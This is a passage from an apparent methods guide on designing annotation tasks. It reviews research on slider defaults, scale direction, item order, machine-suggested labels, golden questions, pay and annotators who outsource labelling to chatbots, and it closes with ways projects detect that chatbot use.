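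The main evidence on sliders comes from *Where Should I Start?*, which reports four web survey experiments with 3,744, 490, 697 and 902 respondents. On 101-point scales, a slider that started at 25, 50, 75 or 100 made respondents significantly more likely to give exactly that value. On 7- or 21-point scales, the starting value had no significant or consistent effect. When the slider had no starting value and appeared only after a click or touch, few answers were missing on the shorter scales but more on the 101-point scales. Respondents found the survey similarly difficult and satisfying whatever the starting value.

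On a long scale, someone who would have said 54 may leave the slider at 50 because it is close enough, whereas neighbouring options on a seven-point scale have visibly different meanings. The result counts against the router example, in which a five-point slider collected false 3s. But it does not show that short scales are safe, because Baillon and colleagues found their effect with only two options, and survey respondents answer a handful of questions while raters may answer hundreds in a row. *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) also found that the handle's initial position affected answers, especially on smartphones, in two surveys of Italian students with 6,343 and 4,124 respondents. Its results on anchoring were inconclusive.

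Some labelling projects use long scales with presets. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) describes a standard method of judging machine translations in which the annotator moves a 100-point slider that starts at the midpoint.

How the software records an untouched slider matters as much as where the slider starts. The survey tool LimeSurvey can store the initial value as the answer when someone submits a mandatory question without moving the slider, according to its manual page *Slider default*. Treating an untouched slider as no answer, however, loses genuine ratings. Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud (2015), in *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?*, tried this in a survey about car insurance that 3,598 people completed. The instructions told respondents to click the handle if its starting position matched their opinion, but many did not. With five-point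 sliders that started in the middle, respondents registered a middle answer about 85% less often than with the other formats. When sliders started at the right, the favourable end, an average of about 8 of the 22 questions were recorded as unanswered. When the researchers filled the gaps with the starting value, most of the differences in average scores between the formats shrank or vanished, which suggests that many people had agreed with the starting value.

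A preset on a valid rating corrupts the data whether the software saves or discards presets that the rater leaves unchanged. Saving them records lapses as judgements, and discarding them removes real judgements at the preset value. A project should start with nothing selected and require an action for every rating. This adds one click for each item whose correct rating would have been the preset. Most replies deserve a 1 for toxicity, so raters would make many extra clicks. A preset of 1 would avoid them, but it would also make an unread toxic reply look harmless.

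### Sliders or buttons

Sliders pull answers towards their starting point even when that point is not a valid answer. Brucks and Levav (2025), in *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, compared dragging a slider with clicking a button in studies with 22,722 participants. In earlier comparisons, only the slider had a starting value, so the effect of dragging could not be separated from the effect of the preset. Brucks and Levav gave both formats the same starting point, a placeholder that participants had to leave before they could continue. In their first study, on a scale from 1 to 8, the average answer was 4.75 with the slider and 4.95 with buttons. Across all the studies, the difference was about 0.15 standard deviations.

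The effect reversed when the slider started at the right, and disappeared when people clicked on the track instead of dragging the handle. Brucks and Levav argue that people who drag the handle consider each option as they pass it, so the early options get more attention. Eye tracking supported this explanation. Careful people drag sliders too, so attention checks will not remove the effect.

A shift of this kind does less harm to correlations than an untouched slider. If it moves everyone's ratings by about the same amount, it changes the averages but adds no covariance. The shift becomes a problem when a project merges ratings from two formats or compares its averages with someone else's.

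Funke (2016), in *A Web Experiment Showing Negative Effects of Slider Scales*, also found that sliders with three, five or seven options took longer than buttons, changed the distribution of answers and lowered the response rate, especially on mobile devices. The argument for sliders is that some people like them. Among those in the car insurance survey who had just used sliders and had a preference, 79% of smartphone users preferred sliders to buttons, but only 31% of computer users did. For a short scale on a computer, buttons are the better choice. A project that needs a continuous scale can let annotators click a point on an empty line.

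### The number of scale points

More points allow finer distinctions, but annotators may not be able to make them reliably. Buskirk and colleagues asked one satisfaction question twice, once with a slider and once with buttons. On a five-point scale, 80% of people gave the same answer both times, compared with 56% on an eleven-point scale. This does not show that short scales measure opinions more accurately, because having fewer options makes it easier to repeat an answer by chance. On the eleven-point scale, 89% of people gave two answers within one point of each other, and one point is a much smaller step on that scale.

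Presets are a stronger reason to avoid very long scales. In *Where Should I Start?*, presets had a clear effect only on the 101-point scales. Long scales also collect less detail than their number of points suggests, because people round their scores. Maineri and colleagues found that people did this more often when the slider displayed numbers. A scale of five or seven points, with a short description of each, is a reasonable first choice for rating humour or toxicity. It loses some detail on each item, but an average over several annotators can still fall between the points.

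### The direction of the scale

People tend to choose options near the start of a rating scale, whether it runs from low to high or from high to low. Keusch and Yan (2018), in *Is Satisficing Responsible for Response Order Effects in Rating Scale Questions?*, asked 502 members of an Austrian web panel to judge brand logos and advertisements on six-point scales. A random half saw the scale run from "totally applies" to "does not apply at all", and the other half saw it reversed. For one logo, 51% of people put "attractive" on the low half of the scale when the low end came first, compared with 25% when it came last. All 55 items differed in the same direction, by 14 to 36 percentage points.

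Keusch and Yan used the experiment to test satisficing against anchoring. People who rushed through the survey showed a larger effect, as satisficing predicts. But those who took their time showed it too, and neither age nor education made a difference, although the theory predicts that older and less educated respondents take more shortcuts. Satisficing can explain only part of the effect. Anchoring could explain the rest, and so could misreading, since only the ends of the scales had verbal labels. The effect was also unusually large. Several earlier web surveys had found it for only some questions, and one had not found it at all.

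Showing half the annotators the scales in one direction and half in the other balances the averages, but it can also create a correlation. If all of an annotator's scales run the same way, the two halves of the team will differ on both humour and toxicity, which adds covariance just as a mix of careful and careless annotators does. With equal halves and a gap of 0.3 points on each scale, the added covariance is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.02. With gaps of 0.8 points it is 0.16, as much as the untouched sliders produced in the earlier example. The project should record which version each annotator saw and subtract that version's average from its ratings. Each annotator should keep one direction throughout, because changing direction between items makes mistakes more likely.

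### One question or several on a screen

Putting every scale on one screen saves time because the annotator reads the text once, but one lapse then affects all the ratings. Survey research also supports separating the scales. Eckman and colleagues report that people who face a "select all that apply" list often pick one or two reasonable options and barely look at the rest, while a separate yes-or-no question for each option makes them consider it. However, some people say "yes" to everything.

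Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested this by having 917 paid annotators label 3,000 tweets as containing hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the screen and collected three sets of labels per tweet from each version. They then trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, separately on each version's labels and tested the resulting models on 750 held-out tweets with labels from all five versions. The table shows the share of labels that marked each category and the models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. The accuracy scores are averaged over ten training runs.

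| Version of the screen | Marked offensive | Marked hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
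| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The single screen produced the fewest hate speech labels and the fewest offensive language labels. Annotators also marked hate speech less often when they judged it second for each tweet (C) than when they judged it first (B), and they marked offensive language less often in a second pass through the tweets (D) than in a first pass (E).

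Some of these differences carried over to the models trained on the labels. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had the lowest accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.86 to 0.90 among the other four models but only 0.68 to 0.75 between each of them and this one. For hate speech, the model trained on version C did worst, and the model trained on version E needed more data to reach acceptable accuracy. Training and testing on labels from the same version gave no advantage.

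Kern and colleagues could not say which mechanism was responsible. On the single screen, the hate speech button came first, and annotators may have ticked one box and moved on. They may also have distinguished too sharply between the categories because they saw them side by side. Boredom could explain the lower rates in the second pass. The study had no version of the single screen with the buttons reversed, which would have helped separate these explanations.

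Eckman and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that separate screens give better data. Kern and colleagues conclude more cautiously that no version was clearly better, because nobody knows the correct labels. The direction of the effect also varies between experiments. In an earlier experiment that they describe, annotators labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive on a single screen, but only 33.8% or 35.4% on separate screens, depending on the order.

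Separate screens are most useful when a project cares about the correlation between two labels. Raters can judge humour in one session and toxicity in another, so that their lapses fall on different rows. This roughly doubles the reading. If that is too much work, the screen can keep the text in place and show one question at a time, although a single lapse in attention can then affect both answers. Using a language model as the rater does not remove the problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) treats task structure, batching and the choice of model as sources of uncertainty in machine-made labels.

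### The order of the items

Annotators judge each item partly against the one before. A good translation can make the next look worse by contrast, or act as an anchor and raise the next score. In yes-or-no tasks, people who have just answered "no" may feel that a "yes" is due. Mathur and colleagues tested for these effects by checking whether an annotator's previous answer helped predict the current one after controlling for the item's reference label or score.

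In two yes-or-no tasks, answers tended to alternate more than the items justified. This tendency became clearer when the researchers excluded workers who gave every item the same label. In the translation task with the 100-point slider, scores leaned towards the previous score instead. Among good annotators, this effect was small (a coefficient of 0.03) and faded over the 100 items in a batch. The coefficient was 0.19 among annotators who had failed the quality checks. When annotators rated several emotions in news headlines, the good ones showed no significant effect, perhaps because they gave six other ratings between one rating of an emotion and the next.

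Because all annotators saw a batch in the same order, averaging their scores could not remove the small effect on each annotator, just as it cannot remove the bias from default ratings. With one annotator per translation, translations that followed a high-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one. With 15 annotators, the difference was still 0.12 standard deviations.

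Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each annotator, which turns the shared bias into random noise. It also keeps long texts from clustering at the end of everyone's session, when attention may be lowest. Random order has almost no drawbacks, except in projects that use active learning, where an algorithm picks the next item to label by how much its label is likely to improve the model.

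### Suggested labels

A machine-suggested label is a default that changes from item to item, so an annotator who accepts every suggestion leaves no suspicious run of 3s. The annotator also copies the machine's mistakes, which usually depend on features of the text.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the suggestion was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. Half the participants only had to mark a suggestion as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct value.

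The extra work of compulsory corrections made participants reject fewer suggestions. They missed more of the wrong ones, as satisficing predicts, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with compulsory corrections, at 68% against 66% without them, but there was no clear difference in a statistical model that accounted for other factors.

That small gain in accuracy comes with a change in the kind of error. Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments and gets 900 right. In this invented example, annotators who only flag errors miss 40 of the 100 wrong labels and reject 90 of the 900 correct ones, for a total of 130 mistakes. Annotators who must also supply a correction miss 50 wrong labels and reject 54 correct ones, for a total of 104. Requiring corrections cuts the total by a fifth but leaves more of the model's errors in the data, and a new model trained on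 these labels will learn them. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects, so that answering "incorrect" takes no more effort than answering "correct".

Half the participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start and half saw three correct ones, but this had no effect on their later answers. Among those who had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the labelling rules, so some of the acceptance was due to difficulty and not to haste. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it cannot show how much the suggestions themselves changed the answers.

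*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include such a group. Five annotators tagged each of 200 quotations from community discussions with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. The majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% when the screen displayed GPT-4's tags. For tags on which all five people agreed, the overlap rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted the suggested answers in advance. This agreement came from the shared suggestions, so it doesn't give a project the reassurance that high agreement normally would.

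The suggestions saved no time, although annotators who saw them had the extra task of rating how helpful they were. The suggestions did change the findings; one theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 quotations to 19. GPT-4 also scored higher when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against the assisted labels. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and unnecessary tags, was 0.79 instead of 0.47. The task was subjective, so some of the new tags may have been improvements. Even so, a project should never test a model on labels that its annotators chose after seeing that model's answers.

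The safest arrangement is to show the model's suggestion only after the annotator has answered. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a multilingual labelling project that did this and then used the model's output to help catch oversights. For example, annotators had failed to tag an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. Showing suggestions afterwards saves no time on the first judgement. Earlier studies cited by Eckman and colleagues found that suggestions did save time, so a project with simple, factual labels may decide to accept the risk of showing them first. It should then include some deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many the annotators accept.

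### A "cannot tell" option

If the form has no preset rating and requires an answer, an annotator who cannot judge an item has to make up a rating, and is likely to choose the middle of the scale. A "cannot tell" button keeps these answers out of the ratings. Survey researchers have debated for decades whether such an option also gives people who satisfice another easy way to avoid effort.

The limited evidence from labelling favours including a "don't know" button. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment that offered this option to half the annotators. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the distribution of the other labels did not change. In another project, annotators marked their labels as "uncertain" more often for some kinds of text, and a model had trouble with the same kinds. The option can therefore show where the instructions or categories are unclear. It should sit apart from the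 scale, so that nobody mistakes it for a midpoint, and should take as many clicks as a rating. If one annotator uses it on 20% of items and colleagues with similar items use it on 2%, the project team should check that person's work before concluding that the texts are the problem.

### Testing the screen before the work begins

The experiments on presets, sliders and scale direction come from surveys and similar questionnaires, and their effects may not be the same size in paid labelling. Survey respondents mostly report their own opinions, which they may form on the spot, while many labels have a correct answer. This could make labels less sensitive to the screen. Respondents also see each question once. An annotator who sees the same screen 500 times may learn to ignore the starting position, or may learn that pressing "submit" is enough. Fatigue and pay also differ. Even the labelling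 experiments were short. Beck and colleagues used ten items per person, and Kern and colleagues used fifty.

A pilot can measure how the screen's design affects the labels, so that designers don't have to guess. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (2025) describes a small pilot in which annotators either selected the relevant regions of a picture or started with every region selected and removed the irrelevant ones. Only two annotators took part, which is too few to separate the effect of the screen from their individual habits.

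A project whose tool requires a preset on a five-point scale can estimate how many ratings stay there by starting the toxicity slider at 1 for a random half of its pilot annotators and at 5 for the rest. If a share e of ratings stays at the preset, the two averages will differ by 4e, so averages of 1.9 and 2.3 would imply a share of 0.4 / 4, or 10%. With 500 ratings in each half and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and more if each annotator contributes many ratings. Anchoring would also widen the gap, because some annotators would move the slider but stop too soon. A log of which sliders annotators touched separates the two effects. The share of sliders left untouched is the share of defaults, and any gap among the touched sliders is a sign of anchoring.

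## Assigning, paying and checking annotators during the work

Even with a well-designed labelling screen, some annotators are stricter or less careful than others. How a project assigns texts to annotators determines whether these differences cause scattered errors or a spurious correlation between a text's properties and its label.

### Random assignment, overlap and caps

Suppose a project collects comments from a news site and a gaming forum. In both sources the true mean toxicity is 1.5 on a five-point scale, and the slider starts at 3. One annotator leaves it there on 2% of comments and another on 20%. If the first annotator labels all the news comments and the second labels all the forum comments, the expected means are:

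news: 0.98 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.53

forum: 0.80 × 1.5 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.80

A model could learn from this that gaming vocabulary is a sign of toxicity. If the project instead assigns each comment at random to one of the two annotators, the expected mean rating is about 1.67 for both sources. This doesn't reduce the number of wrong ratings, and the defaults can still link humour to toxicity, but they no longer make toxicity appear to depend on the source.

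Careful annotators also differ from one another. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) studied people who judge search results for Bing. On a 100-point scale, judges' baselines ranged from 7 to 79, and those of the middle half spanned 13 points. A project can correct for strictness by subtracting each person's average, but this works only if everyone saw a similar mix of items. If one person labelled everything from one source, the subtraction would also remove any real difference between that source and the others.

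Annotators can only label text in languages they read, so items can't be assigned completely at random. A project can still use several annotators for each language and assign items at random among them. It should also give some items to more than one person, including bilingual annotators where possible. Without this overlap, the project can't tell whether a forum got higher toxicity ratings because its posts are more toxic or because its annotator is stricter.

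Capping each person's share of the labelling limits the damage one annotator's habits can do. An annotator who labels 30% of a dataset and leaves half of those items at the default fills 15% of the dataset with defaults. A 5% cap would reduce that to 2.5%. A project that uses a crowdsourcing website has to impose the cap itself, because a few workers usually do most of the work there, as Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues note in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. With a cap, the project also has to train more people and has fewer labels from each to judge them by.

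### Fatigue, time of day and position on the screen

Microsoft trained and audited most of the judges in these analyses. It also paid by the hour for the page ratings, which gave judges little reason to rush. Their scores still varied with things unrelated to the pages, including the time of day. Hourly averages ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 points above it, and were lowest between about 2 and 6 in the morning. The pattern remained when Thomas and colleagues accounted for differences between judges. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so a team that had one scored before dawn and the other at lunchtime could choose the worse version.

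Scores also rose by about 1.1 points per hour of continuous work. As a session went on, judges spent less time on each label and their scores varied less, as they drifted towards one habitual answer. Thomas and colleagues think that tired judges found it easier to assume a page was adequate than to check it, though the buttons for good scores may also have been easier to click. The rise was only 0.013 points per label, but it adds up to 2.6 points over 200 labels, which is enough to matter if the same kind of text always comes last.

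The first label of a session anchored later ones. When it was "perfect", judges chose "perfect" 47% more often than usual later in the session, and the influence took about ten labels to fade. Scores also rose with familiarity, by half a point each time a judge saw another page from the same website. Shuffling the items does not remove the familiarity effect, because judges still see common websites more often than rare ones. Spreading each website's pages over many judges reduces it.

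In side-by-side comparisons, people favoured the option on the left. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained people two copies of a results page, one on a normal white background and one on a glaring green that made the text hard to read. The green page got 32% of the votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced judges comparing ordinary pages, the left side gained only about 2%. A project that compares two models should show each one on the left in half of the comparisons.

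In April 2021, a Bing quality score that normally moved by 0.1 points a day dropped by almost 1.5. The drop came mainly from the labels of judges in a few countries and coincided with the start of a major religious festival. New labels brought the score back to normal, but nobody could confirm the cause. Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing all the work for a comparison at the same time, having some items judged again at another time, and considering a limit on labels per session or day. The sizes of these effects are specific to Bing, but Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among less closely supervised workers.

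### Pay and effort

A flat price per item pays less per hour for long items. At $0.10 per text, an annotator earns $6 an hour on short texts that take one minute each, but only $1.50 an hour on long texts that take four. Annotators therefore have good reason to skim long texts, which produces label noise that depends on length.

Hettiachchi and colleagues studied workers who drew boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, each with between 1 and 14 faces. Workers earned $0.16 for a photograph with up to seven faces and $0.44 for one with more. As the number of faces rose, workers spent less time on each face, missed more of them and drew less accurate boxes.

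Tying pay more closely to effort did not improve accuracy, measured by how far the workers' boxes overlapped with the correct ones. Accuracy was 73.7 out of 100 under the original prices, 69.1 when workers earned $0.04 for every face in the photograph, and 59.5 when they received a base of $0.04 per photograph and the rest afterwards as a bonus for correctly marked faces. The researchers suspect that workers were unwilling to do extra work without guaranteed pay. Only golden questions with immediate feedback raised accuracy, to 75.5. The study kept the average pay per face constant, so it tested the form of payment and not the amount. The baseline group had only 24 workers, and some of the smaller differences may reflect who took part.

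Evidence on whether higher pay improves annotation quality is mixed. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, early studies found that it did not, but some of them used easy tasks or very small differences in pay. Later studies chose tasks where more time produces better work, and there higher pay did help. One found that it mainly affected moderately engaged annotators and made little difference to those who were already very engaged or not engaged at all.

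Annotators paid by the hour do not lose money by taking the time to read long texts, although a labelling company that pays hourly may still set quotas that encourage haste. A project that has to pay per item can time annotators in a pilot and use the results to set prices by text length.

### When the task is at fault

Project managers may blame lazy annotators for bad labels that were caused by bad instructions. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five sources of bad labels, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had labelling experience. An "error" occurs when the annotator fails to follow the instructions. "Ambiguity" means that the instructions do not settle the answer, and "impossibility" means that the item lacks the necessary information. "Subjectivity" covers answers that depend on personal values,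 and "identity" covers labels from the wrong kind of annotator, such as a chatbot in a study of human preferences. Retraining or replacing annotators helps with errors and identity problems, but if the task is ambiguous, new annotators will disagree in the same ways.

Managers do not always make this distinction. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. The interviewees themselves more often blamed fatigue and shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment from keywords, than cheating. But all ten were researchers, and nine had managed annotators, so the interviews are weak evidence of how people who label for a living see the problem.

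In Beck and colleagues' experiment with suggested labels, annotators also missed some errors because of difficulty rather than haste. Thomas and colleagues note that task designers know their task so well that they struggle to anticipate what will confuse others, and may set the pass mark too high. None of these studies measures what share of careless answers comes from poor pay or instructions. The claim that these cause most careless answers is therefore unproven, but the evidence is still a good reason to check the task first.

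The pattern of failures helps to distinguish a faulty question from a problem with an annotator's work. If 40% of annotators miss one golden question and about 5% miss each of the others, the question or the instructions probably need rewriting. If one annotator misses 40% of the questions while colleagues miss 5%, the problem is in that person's work. The annotator could still have honestly misunderstood the task, so project managers should ask before they withhold pay or remove anyone.

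### Four kinds of check

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed item | A text that ends "choose 5 for quality" | Annotators can spot it while skimming |
| Infrequency item | "I can read every language in the world" | It tests attention to a questionnaire, not to the texts |
| Golden question | A reply with an obvious insult, which should get a high toxicity rating | It needs a certain answer, and annotators may come to recognise it |
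| Repeated item | The same reply again, 200 items later | An annotator who always gives the same answer passes |

Infrequency items come from surveys and are less suited to labelling. Zorowitz and colleagues found that carelessness in a questionnaire is a poor predictor of carelessness in another task.

Instructed items catch annotators who read nothing, but they are much less effective at catching those who lapse occasionally. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a project that placed three instructed items in every bundle of 30 posts and discarded a person's labels for the bundle if they failed at least two. Someone who always leaves the default rating in place fails all three, provided the default is never the requested answer. If an annotator leaves it in place on a random 30% of posts, they fail two or more items in only 22% of bundles, so about four in five of their bundles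 stay in the data.

### Choosing the golden questions

A test might have ten golden questions, each with two possible answers, one of which is the default. The default is correct for five of them, and the pass mark is 8. An annotator who always accepts the default scores 5 and fails. A careful annotator who is right 95% of the time has only about a 1% chance of failing.

If the default were correct for all ten questions, an annotator who always clicked it would score 10 and pass the check. Picking golden questions at random from lopsided data causes nearly the same problem. If 90% of comments are acceptable, clicking "acceptable" every time earns about 9 out of 10. The correct answers should therefore be spread evenly over the scale. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment on judging search results in which an even spread gave the best labels. But when annotators see the correct answers,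 the choice of examples can bias them, for instance by leading them to expect more toxic comments than there are.

Ten golden questions are too few to catch an annotator who is careless only some of the time. Suppose an annotator accepts the default on 30% of items and is right 95% of the time on the rest. This person passes the ten-question test 73% of the time. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 35, they pass only 20% of the time, while a careful annotator still fails only about 1% of the time. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of golden questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides, or about 32 for 1,000 labels. The pool of golden questions also has to be large, because annotators notice repeated questions.

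### A bonus for passing the test

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, ask how annotators would respond to a bonus for passing such a test. They use a principal-agent model, in which a principal (here, a company) pays an agent (an annotator) for work but cannot see how much effort the agent puts in.

The company announces a base payment and a bonus. The annotator then chooses how much effort to put in, weighing the chance of earning the bonus against the extra work. The company estimates this effort from the answers to n golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. In this model, annotators dislike risk, and each further improvement in quality takes at least as much extra effort as the last.

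If the company could observe effort directly, it could pay for the right amount. If it relies on a test instead, a careful annotator may lose the bonus through bad luck, so the company has to offer more to make up for that risk. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the company's outcome and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Increasing n from 10 to 40 reduces the gap to about 40% of its original size, and increasing it to 100 reduces the gap to about 22%. These figures are only a guide, because the formula describes the trend for large n.

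This is slow by the standards of ordinary statistics. If the annotator's effort were fixed at a level above the pass mark, the chance of wrongly withholding the bonus would fall exponentially as the test got longer. But a longer test is more predictable, so the annotator can ease off until the work is only slightly better than the pass mark requires and still expect the bonus. With such a small margin, bad luck can still push the score below the pass mark. Adding golden questions therefore helps, but with diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues suggest between a few tens and a hundred.

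They also recommend test questions whose answers are certain and that resemble the rest of the work. For preference labels, they use a reward model to pick the pairs about which it is most confident. In most of the six datasets, the model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. This saves work but could build the model's bias into the test. If the model favours long responses, for example, annotators could pass by choosing the longer one. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the selection. The experts could also balance the correct answers, because annotators who always click the default can pass if the answers follow the distribution of the data too closely.

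### Golden questions against instructed items

Liu and colleagues tested their advice on Prolific with 90 annotators. Each saw nine pairs of chatbot responses and chose the safer response in each pair. Two pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Half the annotators saw these checks as ordinary golden questions, while the other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select.

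| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs after passing both | Accuracy after failing at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed items | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated good annotators from weaker ones more clearly, but the two differences are only about four points apart, which could be due to chance with 45 people per group and seven pairs each. We would also expect this result if some annotators were attentive but bad at the task, because a golden question tests both attention and judgement. In one instructed item, annotators were told to choose the less safe response, which gave advice on hurting a former partner. An annotator who compared the two responses carefully but overlooked the instruction would have failed the check.

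Liu and colleagues suggest that golden questions also influence how carefully people work. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the people who passed may have been better annotators from the start. Golden questions are still the better choice for a labelling project when the correct answers are known for certain, because they test the skill the project is paying for.

### Repeated items and annotators who never change their answer

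Many preference labels have no certain answer, which makes it hard for an expert to judge an annotator's effort by checking a few of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *How Humans Help LLMs* that, in three of four datasets, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell high effort from low with reasonable confidence. With that much checking, the company could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

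They propose showing some pairs to the same annotator twice and counting how often the two answers match. In their model, an annotator judges a share q of the pairs with care and flips a coin on the rest. A careful annotator still changes the answer with probability d/2. The expected rate of matching answers is:

self-agreement = 1/2 + q(1 − d)/2

If d is 0.1, an annotator who is always careful matches 95% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches 86% of the time, and one who always flips a coin matches 50% of the time. The formula for agreement with an expert replaces 1 − d with c, a number that measures how clearly and how similarly the annotator and the expert prefer one response. If most pairs are close calls and c is 0.3, the always-careful annotator agrees with the expert 65% of the time, and the one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 62% of the time. This three-point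 difference is much harder to detect than the nine-point difference in the first example.

The advantage depends on careful annotators being consistent. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which judges labelled near-identical documents differently 15% to 24% of the time. Projects rarely measure whether annotators repeat their own labels. Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research mention doing so, and that there is no accepted rule for how long to wait before showing an item again.

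Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of paying for consistency. If annotators get a bonus for reaching a pass mark, the gap to the ideal outcome shrinks at the slow rate described above. If pay instead rises in proportion to the share of matching answers, a little more care always earns a little more money. The gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of repeated items, so quadrupling the repeated items cuts the gap to a quarter. Liu and colleagues prove that no other payment scheme improves on this rate.

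The coin-flip assumption is a serious weakness because some careless annotators don't choose at random. Someone who always clicks the response on the left gives the same answer both times, so their self-agreement is 100%, higher than a careful annotator's 95%, and either payment scheme would reward them. The remedy is to swap the two responses when the pair appears again and count agreement only when the annotator chooses the same response, regardless of side. The table assumes that careful annotators have no preference for either side.

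| Annotator | Self-agreement, same order | Self-agreement, order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 95% | 95% |
| Always flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% |
| Clicks left on the longest 20% of pairs, careful on the rest | 96% | 76% |
| Always chooses the longer response | 100% | 100% |

Swapping the responses exposes annotators who give up on long pairs. Without the swap, the check would rank them slightly above careful annotators. Swapping doesn't expose annotators who always pick the longer response, so catching them requires golden questions in which the shorter response is clearly better.

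Swapping has no good equivalent for ratings, because a slider left at 3 on a five-point scale stays at 3 when the scale is reversed. Repeated ratings can reveal random clicking, but only golden questions with correct answers away from the default will detect an untouched slider.

### Annotators who hand the work to a chatbot

A chatbot can pass all four checks because it follows instructions, rejects absurd statements, answers easy golden questions correctly and usually gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Like default responses, its mistakes raise agreement between annotators, because those who use the same chatbot tend to make the same mistakes.

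Estimates of how often workers use chatbots depend on what researchers count. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed chatbot-written text in their data. In earlier studies they cite, an estimated 30% to 40% of workers used chatbots for writing tasks, and 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. These figures count researchers or workers, and they concern writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort.

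Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, counted submissions instead. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, they had used it for only 1% of submissions. This rate had not noticeably risen over time. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so the problem extends beyond writing tasks.

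This is the best evidence so far, but the true rate could be higher, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, which the researchers could not observe. It could also be lower, because weekly ChatGPT users probably get more help from it than the average worker. Long labelling shifts may also differ from the typical Prolific study. Longer submissions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, and if the same is true of longer texts, chatbot errors would be another source of noise that depends on length.

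The top 5% of workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%. Capping each person's share of the work therefore helps here too, as does tracking workers across projects. Sehgal and colleagues also found that workers who used ChatGPT ran almost no risk of rejection. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions had clearly forbidden AI.

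Some projects now take precautions against annotators using chatbots. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that an annotator comparing pairs of research plans was caught using one in a pilot. The researchers then added warnings and hid instructions in white text, which a chatbot would receive if an annotator pasted in the whole task. The project in *Whose Assessment of Distress?* forbade AI, blocked known browser-based agents, and flagged people who selected or copied text. None of this stops someone from photographing the screen with a phone. A project can also run its candidate golden questions through popular chatbots and keep some that careful people answer correctly but the chatbots get wrong. Such questions will become harder to find as chatbots improve.

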